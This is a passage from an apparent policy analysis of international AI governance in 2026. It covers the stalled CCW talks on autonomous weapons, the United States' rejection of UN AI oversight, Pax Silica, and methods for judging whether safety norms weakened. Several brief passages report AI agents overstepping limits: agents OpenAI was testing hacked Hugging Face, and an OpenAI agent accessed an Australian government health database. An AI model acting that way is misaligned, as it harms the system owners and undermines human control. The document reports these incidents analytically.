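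If autonomous weapons protect civilians only when they work reliably, the American humanitarian argument for them supports a rule requiring reliability. References to reliability were cut from the September report after Russia, the United States and others demanded changes. Human Rights Watch doesn't attribute that cut to the United States, but the cut fits poorly with the humanitarian argument.

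### The dispute over observers

The Seventh Review Conference was due to run from 16 to 20 November 2026. A dispute over observer organisations began the week before, at two smaller CCW meetings on mines and on explosive remnants of war. Løvold reports that Russia would accept the agendas only if these organisations spoke in a single slot at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". It also wanted an assurance that the whole slot would end if any party complained. Both meetings finished without adopting an agenda.

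Russia objected mainly to the EU, which has attended as an observer since 1995 and had used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Ireland called the conditions "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. Germany argued that letting one delegation end the session would undermine the conference president. The United States, Britain and Panama objected too.

On 16 November Russia blocked the review conference's agenda, Arete News reported from the opening session (*Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). Delegates went ahead informally to get around the veto, and Russia kept the EU and other observers out (Stanciuc, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, 2026).

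This delay made a treaty less likely, but it is weak evidence that Russia was trying to prevent one. Russia had made the same demands at the meetings on mines and explosive remnants, where nobody was proposing a treaty on autonomous weapons. It also had a separate reason to want the EU silenced, which the United States opposed doing.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots had recorded 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The coalition also counts 130 countries worldwide that support such an instrument and about a dozen that oppose it. These totals measure different levels of commitment, and SIPRI (2025) found that governments' positions were more nuanced than simply for or against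 a treaty.

The United States proposed five more years of talks on voluntary guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, according to Stanciuc. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol, although both had been among the states behind the 2025 working paper.

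The fullest account of the drafting is Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The proposal changed as follows:

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
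| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, presumed to be a protocol; then the same without the presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" disappears |

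Parts of Magnus Løvold's account rest on what delegates told him, because the drafting took place behind closed doors. He also works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. Other reports support the outline of his account. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reported that Reuters saw a draft on Friday that would have had states "progressively develop further rules and other possible measures".

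Løvold attributes the last two deletions to Russia, whose head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised any negotiations. By his account, both Russia and the United States had weakened the text earlier in the week. Under a sentence already in Thursday's draft, the instrument would mostly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". That is close to Russia's position that existing law is enough.

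Supporters made most of the concessions, as the veto-player model predicts. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria had softened their positions because they feared leaving with nothing. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said publicly on Friday that "we cannot leave the table with empty hands".

Because Russia objected, other reluctant governments didn't have to. If Russia had accepted the word "negotiate" at 3:30 in the morning, the United States might have accepted it too, or might have blocked it. The number of governments that objected in the final hours therefore understates how many were unwilling to accept a treaty.

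### The new mandate

Negotiators announced the deal at 4:30 on Saturday morning. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on autonomous weapons under humanitarian law, again by consensus, and will then recommend whether it should be binding. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward".

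The new mandate was a small step forward, because it lets the group write an instrument rather than only elements of one. The word "elaborate" does not rule out a treaty. In 2019 the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, on a proposal that Russia itself sponsored, and the Assembly adopted the finished treaty in 2024. But the cybercrime mandate specified a convention from the start, and that committee could vote if it failed to reach consensus. Losing the word "protocol" probably hurt supporters of a treaty more than losing "negotiate".

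### Votes in New York and refusals in Spain

The General Assembly decides by majority and its resolutions on this subject aren't binding, so a government that votes no registers its opposition without blocking anything. The Assembly has adopted three such resolutions:

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | For | Against | Abstained |
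| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | For | Against | Abstained |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Against | Abstained |

The share of states voting in favour hardly changed, from 91% in 2023 to 90% in 2024 and 93% in 2025. The number in favour jumped in 2024 because 17 more states voted that year. Stop Killer Robots' count of 163 supporters for a resolution in October 2026 is in line with the earlier votes.

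A government can vote for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons without wanting a treaty. In its 2023 resolution, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and in its 2024 resolution it arranged consultations in New York. Japan, South Korea and Britain could vote for these steps and still resist a binding protocol in Geneva. Austria and 20 other states sponsored the text of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

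The largest change was the American vote. The United States supported the first two resolutions but opposed the third, after Donald Trump had returned to office. The third also included language on future negotiations, so the vote alone doesn't show whether the new administration or the new wording caused the change.

The February 2026 summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, didn't require consensus either. Each government decided for itself whether to sign a voluntary declaration, and only 35 of the 85 countries attending did. The United States, China, Russia and Israel did not sign. The United States had endorsed the documents from two earlier summits in the series, at The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, and China had endorsed the one from The Hague.

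The United States turned down a voluntary declaration in Spain, which weakens the case it made in Geneva nine months later for voluntary guidelines instead of a treaty. It may have disliked particular passages of the declaration, but a government that preferred voluntary rules would probably sign some. Its request for five more years of talks looks more like delay, and resembles its approach to space weapons.

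### Was the rule to blame?

The seven states' proposal would very probably have passed under majority voting. The consensus rule allowed a few governments to block it, but doesn't explain why they objected. The rule doesn't always prevent a ban. In 1995, CCW parties agreed to prohibit lasers designed to blind people permanently, before armies depended on them.

Armies could easily do without blinding lasers, but many now regard autonomy as essential. KSL's *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags* attributes the military powers' resistance to fears that rules would reduce the technology's battlefield advantages. The Pentagon created an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, a month before the conference. The American vote in New York and the refusals in Spain also support this explanation, because a refusal in either place couldn't block anything.

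Military interest doesn't always lead a government to oppose a treaty, though. Stop Killer Robots notes that some of the states behind the November 2025 working paper had declared an interest in acquiring autonomous weapons. A government may want such weapons if its rivals have them but still prefer that no country has them.

The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer offer a different explanation in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021). They argue that the campaign copied the strategy of earlier campaigns against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers, although autonomous weapons differ from all of these. A landmine is a particular object with identifiable victims, whereas autonomy is a function that engineers can add to many weapons, so it is harder to define and photograph. The campaign also stressed that machines can't tell civilians from soldiers, but this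 argument weakens if the machines improve. Rosert and Sauer advise campaigners to stress human dignity instead, because even a perfectly accurate machine might wrong a person by deciding to kill them.

They were right about the definitions, and the American argument about reducing civilian harm shows how a claim about accuracy can help opponents of a treaty. But the campaign persuaded most governments that a treaty is necessary, which would be unlikely if its strategy were the main obstacle. A better message might have won over Germany or Japan, but it probably wouldn't have changed Russia's position.

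The most convincing explanation combines the first two. Military interest gave Russia and the United States a reason to resist, and the consensus rule let them block a treaty without persuading anyone. The campaign's choices affected how many governments supported a treaty, but that number mattered little in the CCW.

### Whether to leave the convention

Supporters of a treaty must now decide whether to try forum shifting, which means moving the issue to a body whose rules or members favour their side.

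The best reason to stay in the CCW is that it includes the governments that build most of these weapons. A treaty without the United States, Russia, China and Israel would mainly bind countries that weren't going to deploy autonomous weapons on a large scale. Its members might also leave if they felt threatened by a country outside it, as five did with the landmine treaty. Rules that the major powers had agreed to would be worth more, even if they were weaker.

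Critics answer that thirteen years of talks with those powers have produced no such rules. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, told Computer Weekly that the CCW process is "a dead end". Løvold said Friday's draft seemed designed to keep the talks trapped. The new mandate does help opponents, because until 2028 they can tell anyone who proposes a separate treaty that negotiators are already working on the subject.

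One alternative is to negotiate a new protocol within the convention. A majority of the parties, at least 65, can call a conference to do so, and Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted 66 that said they were ready to negotiate. But under Article 8 the conference would have to adopt the protocol in the same manner as the convention itself, which governments adopted by consensus. Supporters could start negotiations without Russia's permission, but Russia could still veto the protocol at the end.

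A separate process would avoid the veto. Governments negotiated the 1997 landmine treaty and the 2008 cluster munitions treaty outside the CCW. Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries to prepare a parallel process before the review conference opened. A treaty made this way could put some pressure on countries that don't join, as the landmine treaty did. But it would need wealthy members with serious militaries, and the hesitation of France and Germany in November suggests that not all of the 98 states would follow.

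The Arms Trade Treaty shows a third way around the consensus rule. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the treaty at a conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. Russia and China abstained, though China joined in 2020. The major powers had been present for the negotiations, but no single government could block the treaty in the final vote.

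Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same in 2028, and a believable threat to do so might also make the CCW talks more productive. In the earlier illustration, a government whose favourite is 1 accepts only texts below 2, because the alternative is no rules. If the alternative were a treaty elsewhere that constrained it about as much as a text at 3, it would accept anything below 3.

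The Arms Trade Treaty is a less encouraging precedent in other respects. None of the three countries that blocked it was a leading arms exporter, and the United States voted for it. The United States and Russia would probably both vote against a treaty on autonomous weapons. Supporters would also need a text worth putting to a vote in New York. If they keep weakening it in the hope of consensus, as they did in the early hours of 21 November, a majority vote in 2028 would adopt only the weakened version.

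## The refusal of global AI governance at the United Nations

In the weapons talks in Geneva, Russia could keep a treaty mandate out of the text by objecting, but no government has such a veto in the UN General Assembly. The United States has resisted the UN's work on civilian AI in other ways, and in September 2026 President Trump rejected international oversight of the technology in his speech to the Assembly.

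### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

Governments promised two bodies on AI in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement, and the General Assembly created both in August 2025. Neither covers military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence about the technology, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments discuss how to govern it.

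| | Scientific Panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity | All 193 UN members, plus companies, campaigners and academics |
| Decisions | None that bind governments | No vote on rules; the co-chairs write a summary |
| First output | Preliminary report, July 2026 | 18-page summary, 8 September 2026 |
| Mandate | Three years | One more session, in New York on 3–4 May 2027 |

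The panel's reports are supposed to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend any policies because they thought that would politicise the evidence. The panel reported that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. It also found that methods for reliably controlling AI agents lagged behind the agents' abilities, and warned that by the time the evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act.

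The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published their summary two months later. The next co-chairs are expected to work towards "common understandings" on the priorities for international governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). Such understandings would go further than a summary but would still be far from a treaty.

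The General Assembly adopted the founding resolution without a vote, but it voted on the panel's 40 members in February 2026, approving them by 117 to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. The American delegate argued that the panel exceeded the UN's mandate and competence, and said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

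### Resisting without a veto

The UN's rules already protect the United States from AI regulations it doesn't want. The General Assembly can't impose any, and although the Security Council can bind every member state, the United States can veto such a decision as a permanent member. American officials are therefore resisting a shared expectation, less definite than a law, that developers and governments should follow international standards.

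Even so, a vote against a resolution can matter legally. A practice can become customary international law if states generally follow it and accept it as obligatory, but a state that persistently objected while the rule was forming can claim an exemption. In 1996 the International Court of Justice declined to find a customary ban on nuclear weapons, partly because many states had voted against resolutions condemning them or had abstained. Two votes against a list of experts are much weaker evidence against a customary rule, and they showed that almost no other state was willing to join the American objection openly.

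A government can also take part as little as possible. The United States sent Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, to the Dialogue, where she spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and liberty. By sending an adviser instead of a minister, the United States could put its case while giving the meeting little prestige. Such limited participation hurts the Dialogue more than the absence of most other countries would, because the United States is a "critical" state in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense. In a later discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, participants agreed that American engagement would improve any forum's chances.

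Funding is another way for states to participate in the UN. In June 2026 the American ambassador Jeff Bartos praised $570 million of cuts to the UN budget and the loss of 2,900 posts as a historic reform by all 193 members, according to *Jeff Bartos says UN reform is no longer an 'oxymoron'* (Lachter, 2026). Patrick and Zaritsky (2026) argue in *The UN Isn’t Declining. It’s Decomposing* that Washington is breaking up the organisation by supporting some of its functions and letting others decline. The cuts affect the whole organisation, so they are weak evidence of a plan to obstruct its work on AI, but they leave less money for that work.

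American officials also accept discussion on the condition that it leads to nothing binding. Michael Kratsios set that condition for AI when he warned in the Security Council against a "drift toward global governance". American diplomats had once set the same condition for space weapons.

The fear of drift helps explain why the United States would vote against a panel that can only publish findings. In 1988 two UN bodies set up a similar panel on climate change. It published its first report in 1990, and governments signed a climate treaty in 1992. An administration that regrets that treaty has some reason to object before an AI panel's findings become the basis for negotiations. But its objection is to what governments might decide after reading the evidence, and they still could not bind the United States without its consent.

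### Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity statement

The United States has also built a forum of its own. Pax Silica is an American-led group that tries to secure the supply of chips, minerals, energy and other things that AI depends on. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with a declaration that is not legally binding. After the group's second summit, in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, it had 24 members:

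- Founders: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.
- Joined before the second summit: Finland, India, Norway, the Philippines, Qatar, Sweden and the United Arab Emirates.
- Joined at the summit: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama.

The summit also produced a separate text on how governments should treat AI, officially titled the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of Pax Silica, called it the Declaration on AI Opportunity. The 35 signatories include Pax Silica members, such as India, Japan, Qatar and the Emirates, and countries outside the group, such as Bahrain.

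The signatories say they support "pro-innovation regulation" and want to help companies test, deploy and scale "secure and trusted" AI. They also plan to cooperate on energy, minerals, chips and investment. The statement doesn't mention the UN. It sets no limits on AI but doesn't rule them out, so a government could sign it and still require safety tests.

American officials gave it a more combative meaning. At the summit, the deputy secretary of state, Christopher Landau, said "we must dispel the myth of AI global governance" that was developing at the UN and in China's new AI organisation (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)). Helberg called Pax Silica "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy" (IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026)). This was a kind of forum shifting, although Washington changed the subject as well as the venue. Pax Silica's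 members discuss how to supply AI, but they have no process for deciding what AI developers should be forbidden to do.

The group has so far been a rather weak rival to the UN. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* considers it the best available forum for its purpose but finds few tangible results, and reports criticism that it is unfocused and leaves out Canada and Mexico. Its membership has still kept growing. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counted 25 signatories of the founding declaration by August.

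The administration also undermined its own offer. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Kratsios had promised other countries AI infrastructure from American companies, saying "They build it; it's yours" (Kratsios, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). In June, the month of the Pax Silica summit, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). A country that relies on a model running in America doesn't control it, even if American dominance and the protection of critical technology are compatible, as a State Department representative said. By July, Tanner and colleagues report, many of the signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep their access.

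### The week of 21 September 2026

Speakers raised AI in 128 of 194 statements at the opening of the General Assembly that autumn, up from five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Two months before the opening, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had hacked Hugging Face.

On Monday 21 September, the Scientific Panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling". The same day, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must remain under human control (Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*). Neither the United States nor China supported the declaration.

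In a speech, Trump called proposals for international oversight of AI a "globalist scheme" and said the people who had warned about global warming "are now saying that AI is going to kill us all" (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026). He said he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution". He also said in the speech that "there is no global government" (IANS, *Trump criticises UN, multilateralism, declares 'there's no global govt'*, 2026). That is true, and it weakens his complaint, because the UN can't impose a scheme on the United States without the powers of a government.

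On Wednesday the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France, which held the Council's presidency, argued that the subject belonged there because AI gives more people access to knowledge that could help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wanted countries to write common rules within the UN.

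Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that poorly managed AI could be a risk to all of humanity. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that both men asked governments for safeguards and for measures to stop any one company or country from gaining all the power. Amodei was more specific, with proposals on biological weapons, verification and common testing standards. Bengio described AI operating outside human control as a danger that "none can contain alone" (*UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, The News International, 2026).

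Kratsios replied for the United States that such worries did not justify pausing development or constraining AI with new global structures. He instead offered allies a share in the technology's benefits. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, sided with the company leaders and promised to pursue a single set of global standards when Britain leads the G20 in 2027.

Speaking out carried a risk for Amodei, so the executives' appeals cannot all be dismissed as free publicity, even though they were asking for rules from a Council in which their own government has a veto. Earlier in the month, Amodei had published an essay asking companies to improve their models more slowly. Trump responded by calling the existential threat a hoax, singling out Amodei and pointing to the government's criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain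 risk. Altman, who was on the guest list for Trump's state dinner for Xi Jinping that week, was taking less of a risk.

### The sovereignty argument

The administration objects to global governance mainly on grounds of sovereignty. Its officials rely on three premises:

1. Accountability: people should live under rules made by governments they can vote out, and nobody can vote out the UN.
2. Capacity: a large international bureaucracy can't regulate a technology that changes this quickly.
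3. Capture: authoritarian governments would use a global body to spread their own standards.

They conclude that each country should govern AI for itself. Any one of the three premises might justify this, so a critic has to answer them all.

Kratsios stated the accountability premise in New Delhi when he said AI governance has to serve the needs of particular people, "and so it must be local". But a treaty doesn't bypass American voters, since it needs the agreement of the president and two-thirds of the Senate. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, said in 2025 that the UN isn't trying to legislate for anyone and that regulation would stay with sovereign countries (NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*).

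Accountability can also be a reason for international rules. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Australians can't vote out the American officials who decide what precautions OpenAI must take. Their parliament can regulate the products OpenAI sells in Australia, but it has much less influence over how the company builds and tests its agents in California.

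The premise that the UN lacks the capacity to govern AI is stronger. Its panel has 40 members and no inspectors, and its Dialogue has only one more session. The International Atomic Energy Agency shows that an international body can do highly technical work, but its inspectors failed to discover Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War. A copied AI model is easier to hide than a uranium plant. This is a good reason not to have the UN test frontier models now. National institutes could test them under standards that their governments agree on, which is close to what Amodei proposed. American officials who cite the UN's weakness also have to explain why their government celebrates cutting the UN's staff.

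The fear of capture has some basis too. Every country has one vote in the General Assembly, and many governments are authoritarian. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance, as Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reports. But China faces one fewer opponent when the United States stays away. And authoritarian governments don't all want a powerful global regulator. Russia has argued for terms that would keep such a body weak. Its representative told the Security Council that countries should decide on controls at the national level and that dialogue must rest on consensus, according to Shang and Tan's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026).

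Even if all three premises are true, they count against a powerful UN regulator much more than against a scientific panel or an agreement among allies with their own inspectors. Kratsios tried to extend the objection to other arrangements by telling countries not to join efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". But many arrangements are neither. Governments often accept limits in return for others doing the same, while keeping the right to withdraw. Pax Silica is itself non-binding, and Kratsios evidently doesn't consider it merely symbolic.

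Helberg's position is less absolute. In June he said the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies", but was discussing whether to coordinate with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, and had not yet decided how. An agreement on cyberattacks could cover AI agents that break into other people's systems, so it might address some of the Security Council's fears without being called global governance.

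### A status quo or a different norm

In March 2024, the United States and dozens of other countries promoted a General Assembly resolution on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI (EEAS's *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024)). The Assembly adopted it that month without a vote. The resolution made AI safety a legitimate subject for the UN, though it didn't limit what developers could build. When the United States began opposing this work in 2025, it was trying to reverse a recent diplomatic practice that it had helped to start.

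The United States' position on developers has changed less. American officials still oppose binding international limits on frontier AI, so the country is an antipreneur on that subject.

The United States also promotes a newer norm. Helberg said at the June summit that governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction". He proposed "innovation sovereignty", the idea that a country's independence should depend on its ability to contribute to new technology, not on building every component itself. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* cites an executive order of July 2025 that aims for worldwide adoption of American technologies, standards and governance models. The effort to export a governance model suggests that the United States wants to change the status quo.

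American officials also criticise governments that break this norm. In Brussels in April 2026, Helberg said Europe's regulations were driving American companies away and causing a technological lag that would take many years to reverse. He may have been defending American companies' sales as much as a principle, but such criticism is a sign of a norm. The 35 signatures on the June statement also suggest that the norm has some support, at least when stated vaguely enough to suit India and Japan as well as the United States.

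The United States therefore acts as an antipreneur when it resists limits on AI developers, but as a norm entrepreneur when it urges regulators to show restraint. It doesn't always follow its own advice, since the Commerce Department severely restricted AI by cutting off foreign users from two of the world's most capable models. The department feared that someone might compromise the models.

### Whether others shelter behind the refusal

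A government that opposes limits may prefer to let the United States take the blame for blocking them. In Geneva, Russia's objection to a weapons treaty spared other reluctant governments from objecting, and in New York, American opposition may do the same for Russia. Russia did not vote against the Scientific Panel, but its demands for national control and consensus would prevent global limits about as effectively as Trump's would.

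China could also benefit from the US refusal. The News International reports that China asked the Security Council for shared global governance, but it did not support the declaration by the 22 countries two days earlier. As long as Washington refuses all global rules, Beijing can praise them without having to say which ones it would accept for its own developers. This opportunity does not prove that China is sheltering behind the United States. China might instead have disliked the declaration because European governments wrote it without China.

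Most of Pax Silica's members are unlikely to be norm antipreneurs. Finland and Norway led the declaration on human control three months after the summit in Washington. Britain, a founding member, called for global standards in the Security Council, and the European Union kept its AI Act when it joined Pax Silica. These members seem to have joined mainly for chips and minerals.

Limits on frontier AI aren't a priority for many other governments, so they have less reason to hide behind the American refusal. In more than 1,500 written submissions sent before the Geneva Dialogue, most groups ranked safety first, but governments ranked capacity-building (help with the skills and equipment to use AI) first. A country with few computers and no frontier developer can reasonably see exclusion as its more pressing problem. The American refusal suits such a government only if it also opposes limits,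 and its submission doesn't show that it does.

The second Dialogue, in May 2027, should make some of these positions clearer. If the United States takes little part in drafting the common understandings, governments that oppose any mention of limits will have to say so themselves.

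## How far resistance has weakened safety norms

The American refusal at the United Nations is much easier to document than its effect. A government can loudly oppose a limit without changing anything, and a limit can fail for reasons that have little to do with its opponents. Judging the effect of resistance therefore requires a checkable definition of "weakened".

### Four kinds of weakening

Opponents can delay a norm, dilute it, move it to a weaker forum or defeat it. Each would leave different signs.

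| Where to look | Delayed | Diluted | Moved | Defeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International texts | Negotiators miss a date they promised | "Should consider" replaces "must" | Governments refer the matter to a body that can only discuss it | The limit disappears from the text |
| Votes | Leaders postpone the vote | Members strip out duties and pass the rest | Members send the matter to a weaker body | A majority votes no |
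| Laws | The start date slips | The law covers fewer companies or asks less of them | A weaker regulator takes over | A governor vetoes the law or a legislature repeals it |
| Company conduct | A company misses its own deadline | It adds exceptions to its promise | Its own staff replace outside testers | It drops the promise and offers no explanation |
| Public opinion | People want the limit but think it can wait | They come to prefer a voluntary version | They come to trust companies more than governments to set it | Most people reject it |

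The EU, for example, delayed its rules for high-risk AI, and the change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" diluted the weapons mandate.

Any such judgement also depends on the baseline. SB 53, the California law of 2025, is weaker than the bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, but California had practically no rules before it. The norm therefore grew relative to earlier law, but shrank relative to what California might have passed if nobody had objected. Only the second comparison measures the effect of resistance, and nobody can observe what would have happened if Meta and Andreessen Horowitz had stayed silent.

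### Two tests for a claim about causes

Political scientists deal with this problem partly by process tracing, which means following one decision step by step and looking for evidence predicted by one explanation but not by its rivals. In 1997 Stephen Van Evera named several tests, two of which are especially useful here.

A hoop test checks a condition that must hold if an explanation is true. If lobbyists changed a bill, they must have reached someone who could change it before it changed. Meeting that condition is only weak evidence that they changed the bill, because lobbyists also contact many legislators who ignore them.

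A smoking-gun test, by contrast, is a search for evidence that would nearly prove that the lobbyists succeeded, such as an email in which the bill's sponsor writes "I took this out because they asked." Failing to find such an email would not rule out that explanation, because most lobbying leaves no such record.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose an analyst starts out thinking it 50% likely that lobbying changed the bill.

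| Evidence | Chance it exists if lobbying changed the bill | Chance it exists if lobbying didn't | Analyst's belief if it turns up | Analyst's belief if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbyists met the sponsor beforehand (hoop) | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| The sponsor's email credits them (smoking gun) | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |

Much of the public evidence about AI policy consists of meetings, letters and dates, which can rule out explanations but rarely confirm one.

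### The summit declarations

The AI summits are a good international case because each produced a text. The main differences in wording are clear, although nobody appears to have published a systematic comparison.

| Summit | Participation or support | Content on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Acknowledges that it could cause catastrophic harm |
| Seoul, 2024 | The same participants, plus 16 companies | Companies promise safety frameworks; states plan to define risk thresholds |
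| Paris, 2025 | About 60 countries, without the United States or Britain | Notes earlier promises and adds none |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States | Sets no limits on models |

The results of the first three summits were voluntary, as *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) notes, so resistance can't have turned binding promises into voluntary ones. The clearest loss concerns thresholds, the levels of danger that would call for an agreed response. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), states agreed in Seoul that defining them was a key next step. The Paris declaration contains none, so this step has at least been delayed.

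The timing barely allows for the claim that the Trump administration caused the change. Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and the EU's members had endorsed the Paris text by 6 February, so his diplomats had about 17 days to influence it.

The claim fails another hoop test, because the emphasis on safety was already fading. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recounts that the Seoul Declaration placed innovation and inclusivity alongside safety in May 2024. Anne Bouverot, who ran the Paris summit, had co-chaired a French commission whose 2024 report proposed a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and help with computing for developing countries. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) describes how the summits also grew, from 28 participants at each of the first two to more than 90 countries expected in Paris, many of which had no frontier developer.

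Trump's officials therefore didn't start the dilution, though they may have added to it. Bouverot's commission had also proposed a World AI Organisation that would define binding standards, but the declaration didn't create one. A draft that contained thresholds or binding standards, with an American request to delete them, would be clear evidence that Trump's officials weakened the declaration, but no such draft is public.

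### The 90-day review

There is better evidence that resistance weakened the 90-day review of frontier models that White House officials considered in May 2026. According to Basu, Trump weakened the plan after David Sacks and industry leaders objected to the length of the review, and the June order set up a voluntary scheme of at most 30 days.

This explanation passes the hoop tests, since the opponents reached the decision-maker before he decided and objected to the feature that changed. Basu's reporting comes closer to a smoking gun than anything about Paris does. But Trump already disliked regulation, and plans still under consideration often shrink before a president signs them. Dated drafts would help, especially if they showed that the 90 days stayed in every version until Sacks intervened.

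Resistance probably weakened this limit. But no such scheme existed in May, so the norm of testing before release was still slightly stronger after the dispute than before it.

### Rival explanations

State interest can explain a refusal even without lobbying, since a government that wants autonomous weapons will resist a treaty on them whatever the industry tells it. But the same interest can also produce restrictions. ICAS's *Two Visions of Global Governance in the Age of AI* describes how American policy, which at first stressed acceleration, has come to treat frontier models as national security assets, a change that would be unexpected if industry simply got its way.

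Commercial competition can lead a company to weaken its own safety promises, even without a campaign against safety rules. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to allow the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

The harms are also uncertain, and officials may hesitate for that reason alone. In Severin Field's survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), participants' concern rose a little after they read short texts on AI safety, but the data were too weak to show that the readings had an effect. If specialists don't change their views much after reading the case for danger, a cautious legislator may not either.

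Finally, campaigners may have chosen poor messages. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested several messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. Internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. The researchers work for organisations that want more public action on AI, but their result is more credible because it is awkward for campaigners who stress extinction.

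Their tests predate the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which gave campaigners a concrete example. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held that July and August. Conservatives and liberals both responded well to a story that began with jobs and harm to children, moved to the Hugging Face attack and ended with catastrophe. Focus groups can't show how much such a story would change national opinion.

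Some people who cite these rivals are describing another form of resistance. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* attributes American deregulation to the financial and political support that technology leaders gave Trump. If that is right, opponents weakened safety norms without persuading anyone that the norms were wrong.

### What messages do to opinion

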